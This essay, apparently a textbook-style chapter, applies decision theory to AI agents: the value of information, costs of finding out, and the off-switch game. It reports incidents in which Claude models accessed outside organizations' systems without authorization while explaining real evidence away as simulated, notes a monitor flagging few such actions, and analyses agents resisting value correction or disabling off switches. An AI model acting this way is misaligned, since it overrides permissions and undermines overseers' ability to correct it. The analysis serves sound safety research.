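A very low prior makes an agent slow to change its mind, and a prior of zero prevents it from ever doing so. Many Bayesians therefore accept a principle called regularity, under which an agent should give every consistent possibility a prior probability above zero. Neth quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1980 that anyone who broke this rule and then conditionalized would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence for them.

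A designer can give a state of the world probability zero simply by forgetting to list it. The agent may still appear to reason well. For example, if it gives zero probability to a failed launch and a small probability to a faulty safety check, it will conclude that the check is faulty whenever the check returns a bad verdict.

An agent that assigns no hypothesis zero probability can still make its beliefs almost immune to evidence by stretching its favorite hypothesis. If "test copy" comes to mean "test copy realistic enough to show every sign of being live", each new sign is equally likely under both hypotheses and no longer changes the probability. The agent may use this narrower hypothesis only if it gives it a lower prior probability. Suppose it starts at 1% for a live database and thinks that one test copy in a hundred is that realistic, so a realistic copy also starts at about 1%.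 The signs soon rule out the ordinary copies, and the agent should then raise its probability of a live database from 1% to about 50%.

### An agent that doubts its own updating

Evidence also can't convince an agent of something about itself that it gives zero probability. Someone who learns that she has taken a drug that makes people reason badly should trust her next few conclusions less, but she couldn't do so if she gave zero probability to updating wrongly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth concludes that a reasonable agent gives some probability to failing to conditionalize, and calls this attitude modesty.

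Good's proof fails for a modest agent, because an agent that might misread the evidence cannot count on being able to ignore it. Misreading the evidence could lead the agent to do something it now regards as a mistake.

In Neth's example, Ann knows that a coin is fair, and it will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can stay out. Either bet is worth −$0.50 to her, so she would stay out. Before deciding, she may look at the first flip for free. The first flip is no evidence about the second, but Ann thinks there is some chance, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy if she looks. In that case, seeing heads, for example, would make her 90% confident of tails, and she would take the bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her. She should refuse because she thinks she might commit the fallacy, even if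 she never would.

In a second example, the information is useful. The coin now has an unknown bias, and one head raises the probability of another to two-thirds. Ann can stay out, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first flip and updates correctly, she makes the small bet, which is worth about $0.33. If she overreacts, she makes the large bet, which she currently values at −$2. (Neth has her overreact to 90% confidence, but the two bets tie at that level, so she must be slightly more confident to prefer the large one.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε exceeds one in seven.

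The launch decision works the same way. At a 10% chance of failure, a free check that is right 90% of the time is worth 4.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability ε that reading any report, good or bad, would scare it out of launching. The check is then worth 4.5 − 79.5ε, which is negative if ε is above about 6%, so the agent should refuse the check in that case.

Neth generalizes the value of information to cover such agents. In the notation of Good's theorem, it becomes:

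V = Σₑ P(e) × Σₐ P(choose a | e) × EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The agent predicts what it will choose after each result, then values that choice using the probabilities it now thinks the result would warrant. This form of the equation assumes that the agent's errors are uncorrelated with which act is really best. If the agent is certain that it will conditionalize, V equals Good's value. If its errors are uncorrelated in this way, doubt about whether it will conditionalize never raises the value of information, and any such doubt gives free information a negative value for some set of options.

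That last theorem shows that such a choice exists, but not how often an agent will meet one. With a 1% doubt in the launch example, the check is still worth about 3.7, so the agent runs it. Before predicting a refusal, an assessor needs to estimate the agent's error rate and how bad an error would be.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubt in machines. The first is that conditionalization can be too hard to compute. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact conditionalization is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Later work showed that approximating it is also NP-hard, and that with continuous quantities exact conditionalization is not always computable. These results concern the worst cases, and an agent may find most of its actual problems easy, but it could rarely be certain of that in advance. The second reason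 is that a computer is a physical object that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know that it could too.

An agent that avoids assigning zero probabilities, as a good Bayesian should, can have a good reason to turn down free information. People act on such reasons when they grade papers without seeing the names, or refuse to talk to a manipulator who says only true things. A coding agent might likewise decline to read messages that strangers have written to steer it. But it could also use the same reason as an excuse to ignore its supervisors. One sign of an excuse is selectiveness, such as when the agent distrusts its own judgment only about evidence that would stop its task.

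### Openness about values

An agent can also be unsure what it wants. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the example of an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they work out that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Neither learns anything new about the orange. The example introduces a counterpart of Good's theorem that applies to clarifying one's values.

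They work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a utility. Any proposition can be split into finer ones, so an agent can distinguish ways of doing an act it has thought of only roughly. For example, "clear out the old records" might split into deleting them and moving them to cheaper storage. Suppose the agent values the rough act at 10. It expects reflection to show that one version is worth 14 and the other 6, but it can't yet say which, and it thinks it would be equally likely to do either if it acted now. If it reflects first, it can pick the version worth 14 instead of settling for an expected 10.

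The proof generalizes this example. If the finer acts have utilities u₁ and u₂, and the agent would do the first with probability q, then the better of the two is worth at least q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂, and strictly more unless they are equal. Reflection that costs nothing therefore has a strictly positive expected value, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The agent's present valuation of the rough act equals the average of the valuations it expects to reach on reflection. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
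- The agent thinks it possible that the finer acts will differ in value.

An agent that guards its present goals could accept some reflection. The machine that wants only titanium cubes may never have considered whether a hollow cube counts, and it would do better to settle that before building a trillion cubes. But such an agent might not accept correction by its overseers. Suppose the coding agent now values deletion at 10 and cheap storage at 6, and its overseers offer to retrain it to value deletion at 0 and storage at 14. The reflection principle fails here because the agent doesn't expect its later valuation of deletion to equal its present one on average. After retraining, it would choose cheap storage, which it now values at 6, over deletion, which it now values at 10. The agent therefore distrusts its future values, much as Ann distrusts her future beliefs.

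London and Mohseni restrict their result to changes that make the commitments an agent already endorses more precise, and set aside changes that replace its preferences. Whether a correction clarifies an agent's preferences or replaces them depends on its goal. An agent trying to do what its overseers want can take "we meant storage" as a clarification, but one trying to free disk space can't. The possibility assumption also fails for an agent that is certain its goals are already complete, because it again assigns zero probability to the alternative.

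### Agents that pass over what they find

Language models have no list of priors to inspect, so we have to judge how open they are to new evidence from their behavior. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that current agents built on these models explore by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution, and do not use what they encounter to update a predictive model of their surroundings. If so, they may learn little even from a large amount of new information.

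Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested something close to this by placing a complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment, usually as a file with an obvious name. They measured how often the agent came across the solution and how often it then opened or used it. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on three sets of tasks, with ten attempts at each task.

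| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks through apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution in 97.5% of runs, and called the command in 0.5%.

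An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap or a way of cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench Verified, over 96% of the agents that passed over the solution never mentioned it. What a model writes may not be the real cause of what it does, but other results also suggest that agents often didn't register that the solution mattered. When a message prompted gpt-oss-120b to reflect at the moment of discovery, the rate at which it used the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. When the instructions told it to run the file, the rate was 95%, so it was able to use the solution.

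Adding a file-editing tool made agents better at the software tasks but less likely to use a solution they had seen. Telling agents to explore and investigate every file raised the rate of use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks lowered the rate, and all three attempts to train agents to take more notice failed. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training on smooth demonstrations teaches agents to fetch what they are looking for and ignore the rest.

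All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The finding still matters for oversight because the planted information would have helped the agents with their own tasks. If an agent can overlook useful information, an assessor who sees it continue after a warning should consider inattention before concluding that it deliberately avoided the warning.

### Agents that explain the evidence away

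In a more serious group of cases, the agents noticed the evidence but explained it away. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated.

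Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased toward calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

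The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of the steps in its written reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had a direct question to answer and did not have the instruction that everything was simulated. An agent with that instruction should start with a low probability that its surroundings are real.

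But the probability should then rise as the signs accumulate, and here it fell. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the figure was about 15%, and it then stayed close to zero for a long stretch. When outside systems reacted to what the model had done, it took them for scripted actors. As in the database example, it treated whatever it found as part of the simulation and never systematically tested whether it was in one.

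The model's choices also did not follow its stated beliefs. Anthropic added signs that the target was real to the record just before the model committed to the plan. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came between them. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum contributed to the bias.

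An internal research model made more effort to check. After its assigned target shut down, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It counted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66%. It did eventually recognize a real company and stop, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. When it could end the task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. As in the launch example, an agent that can't decline a task may be looking for an interpretation of the evidence that lets it continue.

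Whether evidence changed Claude Opus 4.7's behavior depended on which fact Anthropic varied. The model said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of runs instead of 69%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. An assessor who had tested only proof that the company was real would have called the model closed-minded, although it did respond to evidence about permission that it had not looked for itself.

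These findings rest on a handful of incidents, edited records and language models acting as graders. Anthropic found no single cause in training, but one possibility is that many training environments are simulations, which may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

### What capability does and does not imply

A capable agent can usually recognize what evidence means when asked. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 did, and gpt-oss-120b could follow a solution once someone pointed it out. But a capable agent may not ask itself what the evidence means halfway through a task, or accept an answer that would end it.

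More thinking helps in some settings. Engländer and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's rate of using solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high effort. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every effort level.

Openness also doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, in simulated scenarios designed to provoke it. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, the later Mythos 5 did worse at about 4, and the still later and more capable Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic took a copy of the half-trained Mythos 5 and trained it further with more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. That copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

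A more capable agent can also be better at arguing for the conclusion it prefers, and may convince others. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on a Claude model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when it could not.

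## Counting what it costs to find out

An agent may be right to do without information even when that information is sure to improve its choice. The net value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus everything the agent gives up to get the information. An agent that chooses well looks for information only when this net value is above zero.

### The rule and the launch decision

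Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, state the rule for AI agents that can ask a question, retrieve a document or call a tool before committing to an answer. They start from the Bayes risk, the expected loss of the best decision the agent can make with its present beliefs:

R(q) = min over d of Σₓ q(x) × ℓ(d, x)

Getting the information is better than acting now exactly when:

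R(q) − Σₒ q(o | a) × R(q(· | o, a)) > λ × c(a)

- x is the fact the agent doesn't know, such as whether a launch would fail, and q(x) is the probability it gives to each possibility.
- d is a final decision, and ℓ(d, x) is the loss it brings if x is true. A gain counts as a negative loss.
- a is a way of getting information, and o is one of the answers it might produce. The agent expects that answer with probability q(o | a).
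- q(· | o, a) is the agent's set of probabilities after it conditionalizes on the answer.
- c(a) is the cost of getting the information, in tokens, minutes or money, and λ converts that cost into the same units as the losses.

The left-hand side is the value of information from Good's theorem, written with losses instead of utilities. The right-hand side is the price.

Dutta and colleagues also give a rule that counts how much the agent's uncertainty would shrink, whatever the uncertainty is about. This rule agrees with the Bayes-risk rule if the agent's only job is to state its probabilities under a logarithmic penalty for error. Otherwise the two rules can give different results. Reading a year of logs would remove a lot of the coding agent's uncertainty, but if nothing in them bears on the deletion, the left-hand side of the Bayes-risk rule is zero.

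The payoffs in the launch example come from Tafveez's scenarios, which also charge for the check. As before, the check is worth 150 times the chance of failure to an agent that must otherwise launch at once. (Because this agent can halt only if it checks, the first risk in the formula is simply the risk of launching.) Subtracting the price gives the net value:

| Chance of failure | Value of the check | Net value at a price of 10 | Net value at a price of 30 | Net value at a price of 60 |
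|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

At a 10% chance of failure, the check is worth buying only at the lowest price. At 40%, the agent breaks even if the check costs 60, and at 70% it should buy the check at every price.

An agent that could decline to launch without checking first would buy fewer checks. At 70% the check is worth only 30 to it, so it gains 20 at the lowest price, breaks even at 30 and loses 30 at a price of 60. An agent can therefore reasonably skip an expensive check on a very risky launch if it then declines to launch, but launching unchecked would be a serious mistake.

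Even a small cost can stop the overconfident agent from checking. It puts the chance of failure at 1%, so it values the check at only 1.5 and launches without it if the check costs 2. Overseers who put the chance at 40% would gladly have the check run at a cost of 50.

### Money, delay and other people's time

A fee is the same whatever the stakes, but delay usually reduces the payoff by a percentage. Suppose a successful launch loses 5% of its value for each day the agent waits. At a 10% chance of failure, launching at once is worth 75 on average. Checking first is worth about 77 if the check takes three days and about 73 if it takes four, so the agent should check first only if it can finish in three days.

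Asking a person also takes their time and attention. A company pays for that time as well as for its agent's tokens, but the agent considers only the costs that its training or instructions have made it care about. It will ask too often if it ignores its supervisor's time, and too rarely if it has learned that any interruption is bad.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents ask people the right questions. A simulated operator holds facts that are missing from the request and the records, and the agent has to find the few that would change its decision. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could alter the best decision, and nobody has to judge whether a question sounds sensible.

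### The cost of working out whether to look

An agent can also find things out by thinking. The coding agent may already have the retention rule and still need to work out whether it covers these records. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the resources the computation uses, usually time or energy. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, an agent following this principle stops thinking and acts when no further computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to how much a language model reasons before it answers.

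Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent could ask whether that estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth asking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent can choose its computations perfectly only by doing far more computation one level up. An agent that reasons well may therefore do better not to deliberate about how to deliberate, since it would reach the same answer with less computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that several versions of the problem of choosing how to deliberate are computationally hard, including choosing a limited number of information-gathering steps to work out the state of the world.

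Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options and sees the reward only if it pays a fee. It should pay when the expected value of seeing the reward is greater than the fee. For options that either give a reward or don't, calculating exactly when to pay means covering a number of situations that grows as n²ᴷ, where n is the number of rounds and K the number of options. With 10,000 rounds and six options, as in one of their experiments, that is about 10⁴⁸ situations.

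The agent uses a rule of thumb instead. It estimates how many paid looks it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best one, and multiplies that number by the fee. It pays for a look only if the total is small enough compared with what it expects to lose by committing now.

Many agents gather information out of habit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) observes that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asks one round of clarifying questions and that SWE-agent, a coding agent, starts by reading the existing code. A habit spares the agent from deciding whether to look, but it doesn't adjust to the stakes. An assessor who knows an agent's habits may predict its behavior better than one who calculates what each look would be worth.

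### Experiments that do harm

The coding agent could find out whether the database is live by deleting one record and waiting for a complaint. But if the database is live, this test does some of the damage it was meant to prevent. The agent has to weight that damage by its probability and count it against running the test. It should prefer a source it can check without changing anything, such as the connection settings.

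*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores no matter what harm it risks. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes choices that are as good as possible, whichever of the environments under consideration it is in. It must keep trying everything, infinitely often, because something it has been avoiding might turn out to be best. If its actions can lead to its own destruction, it will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which here means no longer able to reach that outcome. Being incapacitated in this sense wouldn't hinder a chess program, but an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane has lost most of its control over it.

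The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't offer the agent near-perfect rewards forever, and applies to agents that must learn to do as well as possible in the long run. An ordinary agent can avoid the result by giving up that guarantee and leaving some questions unanswered.

### Consequences of asking and knowing

In one of Tafveez's conditions, requesting the safety report triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project. Suppose the review cancels the project with probability k, whatever the report contains. At a 10% chance of failure, checking is worth 90(1 − k) and launching at once is worth 75, so the agent should check only if k is below 1/6. At a 40% chance of failure, launching at once is worth nothing, so checking is better unless cancellation is certain.

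The agent's goal matters even more. A bad finding is useful to an agent that cares whether the launch succeeds, because it prevents a loss of 150. Another agent might value launching at 100, whether or not the launch succeeds. If a check takes no resources to run but has a 40% chance of blocking the launch, running it lowers this second agent's expected value by 40, and the agent would give up as much as 40 to avoid it. Good's theorem still holds, because a check that can take away an option isn't free in his sense.

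Duties can also make finding out less attractive. If the coding agent has to write a report on every violation it finds, each look at the retention rules may create extra work. Asking a question can also reveal what the agent is interested in. If it asks whether anyone reads the logs, its supervisors may start reading them. To predict what the agent will do, an assessor has to weigh these consequences as the agent would, even where the overseers would regard the review or the extra attention as a benefit.

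### When to stop searching

The Bayes-risk rule compares acting now with getting one piece of information and then acting. Dutta and colleagues warn that looking only one step ahead doesn't always produce the best overall plan. The weak safety check that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing on its own when the chance of failure is 10%. But bad verdicts from two independent checks raise that chance to 64%, and an agent free to decline would do so. Suppose each check costs 2 and the agent runs the second only if the first verdict is bad. This plan gains 6 on average, before checking costs of about 2.5, but an agent that looks one step ahead would never run the first check.

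Krueger and colleagues point out the same problem with paying to see rewards. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so a shortsighted agent stops paying too early. In the simplest version of their problem, the best plan is to pay for feedback for a while and then stop for good. If an observation isn't worth the fee now, it won't be worth it next round, because the agent will know no more and have less time left to use what it learns. An assessor who watched only the later rounds could easily conclude that the agent had never wanted feedback.

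*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives another reason to wait, for a language-model agent that can pass a problem to a more reliable helper. Suppose a wrong answer costs 150, the helper costs 20 and is right 95% of the time, and the agent is 80% sure of its own answer. Answering has an expected cost of 30, and asking for help has an expected cost of 27.5. But suppose the agent can first reason further, at a cost of 1, and is equally likely to end up 95% or 65% sure. At 95% it would answer, at an expected cost of 7.5, and at 65% it would ask for help. Reasoning first therefore costs 18.5 on average. The agent doesn't expect to become more confident on average, but half the time it will no longer need help.

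Ding and colleagues study a case simple enough to solve exactly. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. It can guess at any time, which ends the game, or open a box to check, which multiplies whatever it eventually wins by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They show that the agent need only consider the likeliest remaining box. If q is the probability that this box holds the prize, the value of a set S of remaining boxes is:

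V(S) = max{ q, γ × (q + (1 − q) × V(S without that box)) }

The first term is the value of guessing and the second is the value of checking. When one box is left, its value is 1.

In one of their examples, the probabilities that each box holds the prize are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Guessing the most likely box is worth 0.68. If the agent checks that box first and finds it empty, the next box is 87.5% likely to hold the prize, so checking first is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192. The agent should therefore guess without checking, unless γ is above about 0.71.

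A simpler rule is to guess as soon as q exceeds γ. Guessing is always right in that case, because an agent that checks can't win more than γ. But guessing can also be better when q is below γ. If γ were 0.7 in this example, guessing would still be slightly better than checking (0.68 against 0.672).

They tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 100 such problems, each with three boxes. When the model knew the probabilities and could reason before acting, it followed the best policy in 94% of the problems and earned 0.625 on average, compared with 0.649 for perfect play. It followed the best policy in only 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. In the example above, the model without reasoning first opened the box with a 4% chance, then opened the most likely one, and finally guessed the third, when the prize was worth at most 0.04.

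In a more realistic task, the model answered factual questions and could look up a document first, again for a discounted reward. Always looking gave 57.8% correct answers and an average reward of 0.213, while never looking gave only 22.6% correct answers but a slightly higher reward of 0.226. The model earned 0.283 when it reasoned about whether to look, and 0.293 when it also had a corrected estimate of how likely it was to know the answer. The correction matters because an agent that misjudges what it knows will also misjudge the value of looking. On a standard measure, it cut the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

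Training on the reward alone didn't teach the model to adapt. On a task that involved reading data files, where the file name hinted at the format, the model could test the format first or try some code without testing. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested first, regardless of the relative penalties for testing and for trying code. When the researchers supplied estimates of the likely format during training, it varied its approach, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. Bad estimates were worse than none. The average reward was 0.203 with confidently wrong estimates and 0.251 with estimates that treated every format as equally likely.

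Agents can also keep searching when they already have what they need. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which each of 14 options had its own inspection price and the agent could claim only one. The original model found an option worth 93.29 after two cheap inspections. It then inspected the other 12, paid 134 in total, claimed the same option and ended at −40.71. A further-trained version of the model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 in total, claimed that option too and ended at 66.29.

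The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1979 when to stop searches like this. Each uninspected option has a cutoff. If the agent already had something worth that much, inspecting the option would just break even on average. Suppose an option costs 10 to inspect and has a 20% chance of being worth 150, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its cutoff is 100, because 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 10. If the options are independent, the agent should inspect the one with the highest cutoff first, and stop once it has found something better than every remaining cutoff. It should ignore money it has already spent.

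Shen and colleagues present this pair of runs as an illustration, not an estimate of how often agents search too long. Training raised the average score on this kind of search only from 0.31 to about 0.38, but the training tasks included no such searches. They also didn't include a related task, in which the model saw options one at a time and could claim only the latest, yet its score on that task rose from 0.35 to 0.77. On both tasks, a perfect score means matching the best result possible with hindsight, which no agent could reliably do.

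### When looking removes an option

Some ways of finding out have no immediate downside but take away something the agent will need later. A laboratory test may use up the only sample. Once a read receipt shows the sender that you have seen a message, you can no longer act as if you hadn't. If the coding agent opens the hidden answers to a test, it can't take that test fairly afterwards.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when reading something limits what they can do later. Each of 60 short stories gave the model a goal and two or three records it could read. The model could then travel back in time once and, in most stories, make one change. Under the information rule, reading a record only informed the model. Under the lock rule, whatever the model had read also stayed true, so it could not make a change that contradicted it.

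In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load onto the van 70% of the time. The model can go back and carry the head to the van. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. Under the information rule, looking at the photo is harmless. Under the lock rule, if the photo shows the head left behind, nothing can then put it on the van, so looking first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The model does need to read another record, a notice that names the gate where the troupe should gather.

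Thirty of the stories contained a trap like the photo. In another 15, the model had to read a key record that locked nothing it needed to change. In the last 15, the key record locked a fact but was still worth reading. A model that avoided traps simply by reading less would do badly on these 30 stories without traps. In the trap stories under the lock rule, the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, reading nothing succeeds 66% of the time, and reading the trap first succeeds 41% of the time, even if the model then plays perfectly.

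Zhang ran five models through 20,520 episodes in total, some of which used versions of the lock rule with different reminders. The table gives the share of trap-story episodes in which each model read the trap.

| Model | Information rule | Lock rule | Lock rule, one reminder | Lock rule, reminder on every record | Lock rule, notes naming what each record locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
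| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

Under the plain lock rule, DeepSeek Flash succeeded in 89% of episodes, close to the 91% that the best policy would have achieved on the same draws. Haiku succeeded in 82%, Luna in 76%, Sonnet in 67% and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 45%.

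Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. They played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. When they had read a trap that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna tried to make that change anyway in only 5% and 2% of cases. Sonnet tried in 39%, but nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail, and usually added that it had nothing to lose by trying. The three models also didn't simply read less under the lock rule, since they each read the key record in at least 89% of episodes in the stories that required it.

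The models often failed to apply the rule before they looked. In the replies that Zhang examined, Haiku and Sonnet mostly described the trap as a way of finding out which change to make, which is what it would be under the information rule. In a story about calligraphy scrolls, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed about 60% of the time and that an unfavorable photo would make the task impossible. It read the photo anyway, which cut its chance to 30%, without comparing the two figures. DeepSeek Flash made the comparison in the same story and didn't read the photo. So when an agent loses an option by looking, an assessor shouldn't assume that it weighed the loss and accepted it.

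The single reminder was a sentence added to the rule, stating that reading a record "can make some changes impossible". It removed about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Putting a similar sentence under every record removed nearly all of these models' trap reads, even though the sentence didn't distinguish traps from harmless records. Notes naming what each record locked worked no better. The three models could evidently infer what a record would lock, but did so reliably only with a reminder at each one. Neither kind of reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

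Sonnet is a larger model than Haiku but read the trap about twice as often. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the difference, since Haiku still read the trap in 24% of episodes when run at Sonnet's higher effort setting. Sonnet wrote less than half as much as Haiku before each step, but Zhang didn't control the length of the reasoning and so can't say whether that was the cause. Paraphrasing the rule without changing its meaning raised Sonnet's rate to 77% and lowered Luna's to 25%, so the exact percentages apply only to these prompts.

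The stories are small and artificial, and their prompts explicitly state the cost of looking, which real tasks rarely do. For deployed agents, Zhang suggests attaching a reminder to each tool's description instead of stating it once in the general instructions. This is untested, and similar hints in tool documentation had no measurable effect in another benchmark Zhang cites. Zhang also didn't try putting the reminder on every record in the stories where a record locks something but is still worth reading, so it might make agents skip records they should read.

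## Judging whether an agent that wants to learn will also defer

Suppose the coding agent asks its supervisor whether it may delete the old customer records, and she says no. The agent now has good evidence about what she wants, but it may still delete them. Deference means proposing an act and then doing what the human decides, including stopping. The best-known argument that a machine would defer treats deferring as a way of learning, but an agent can learn from a human's answer without deferring to it.

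### The off-switch game

The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues. The game's two players are a human and a machine. The machine is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. She knows U, but she can't fully write down her preferences, so the machine has only a probability distribution over U. Its only aim is to maximize her utility.

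The machine moves first, and the human moves only if it waits for her.

| Machine's move | Human's response | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | None | U |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Propose the act and wait | Allows it | U |
| Propose the act and wait | Switches the machine off | 0 |

Disabling the off switch counts as acting without asking. A human who makes no mistakes allows the act if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the machine off. To compare the machine's options, we need two quantities:

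- G is the probability that the act is good for her, multiplied by its average benefit when it is good.
- L is the probability that the act is bad for her, multiplied by its average harm when it is bad.

Acting without asking is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because she allows every good act and blocks every bad one. So deferring beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L, which is never negative and is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the act is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compare this theorem to Good's, because the machine learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

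The machine gains from waiting only because her decision depends on U. If it expected lightning to strike the switch at random, waiting would never be better than its best other option. The machine must also be uncertain about U. If it is certain, either G or L is zero, so it gains nothing by letting her decide, and any chance that she will decide wrongly is a reason not to let her.

### Booking a hotel

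Neth retells a 2019 example from Stuart Russell, one of the four. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. That gives a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −20. G is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth 18 − 8 = 10, and deferring is worth 18.

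Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Rob now sees a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, by 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, by 5 on average. G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### When the answer may be wrong

So far Alice's answer has always matched her preferences. Neth asks what happens if Rob might receive a misleading signal, meaning a response that doesn't match what she really prefers. Rob might mishear "yes" as "no" over a bad line. Alice might be lying, or deceiving herself about what she wants.

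Let e be the probability that the answer is wrong, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the confident Rob, the value of deferring has three parts:

1. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel. She then says yes with probability 1 − e, and the booking is worth 45 on average. This adds 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5e.
2. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it. She then wrongly says yes with probability e, and the booking is worth −5 on average. This adds 0.1 × e × (−5) = −0.5e.
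3. Whenever she says no, Rob doesn't book, which adds nothing.

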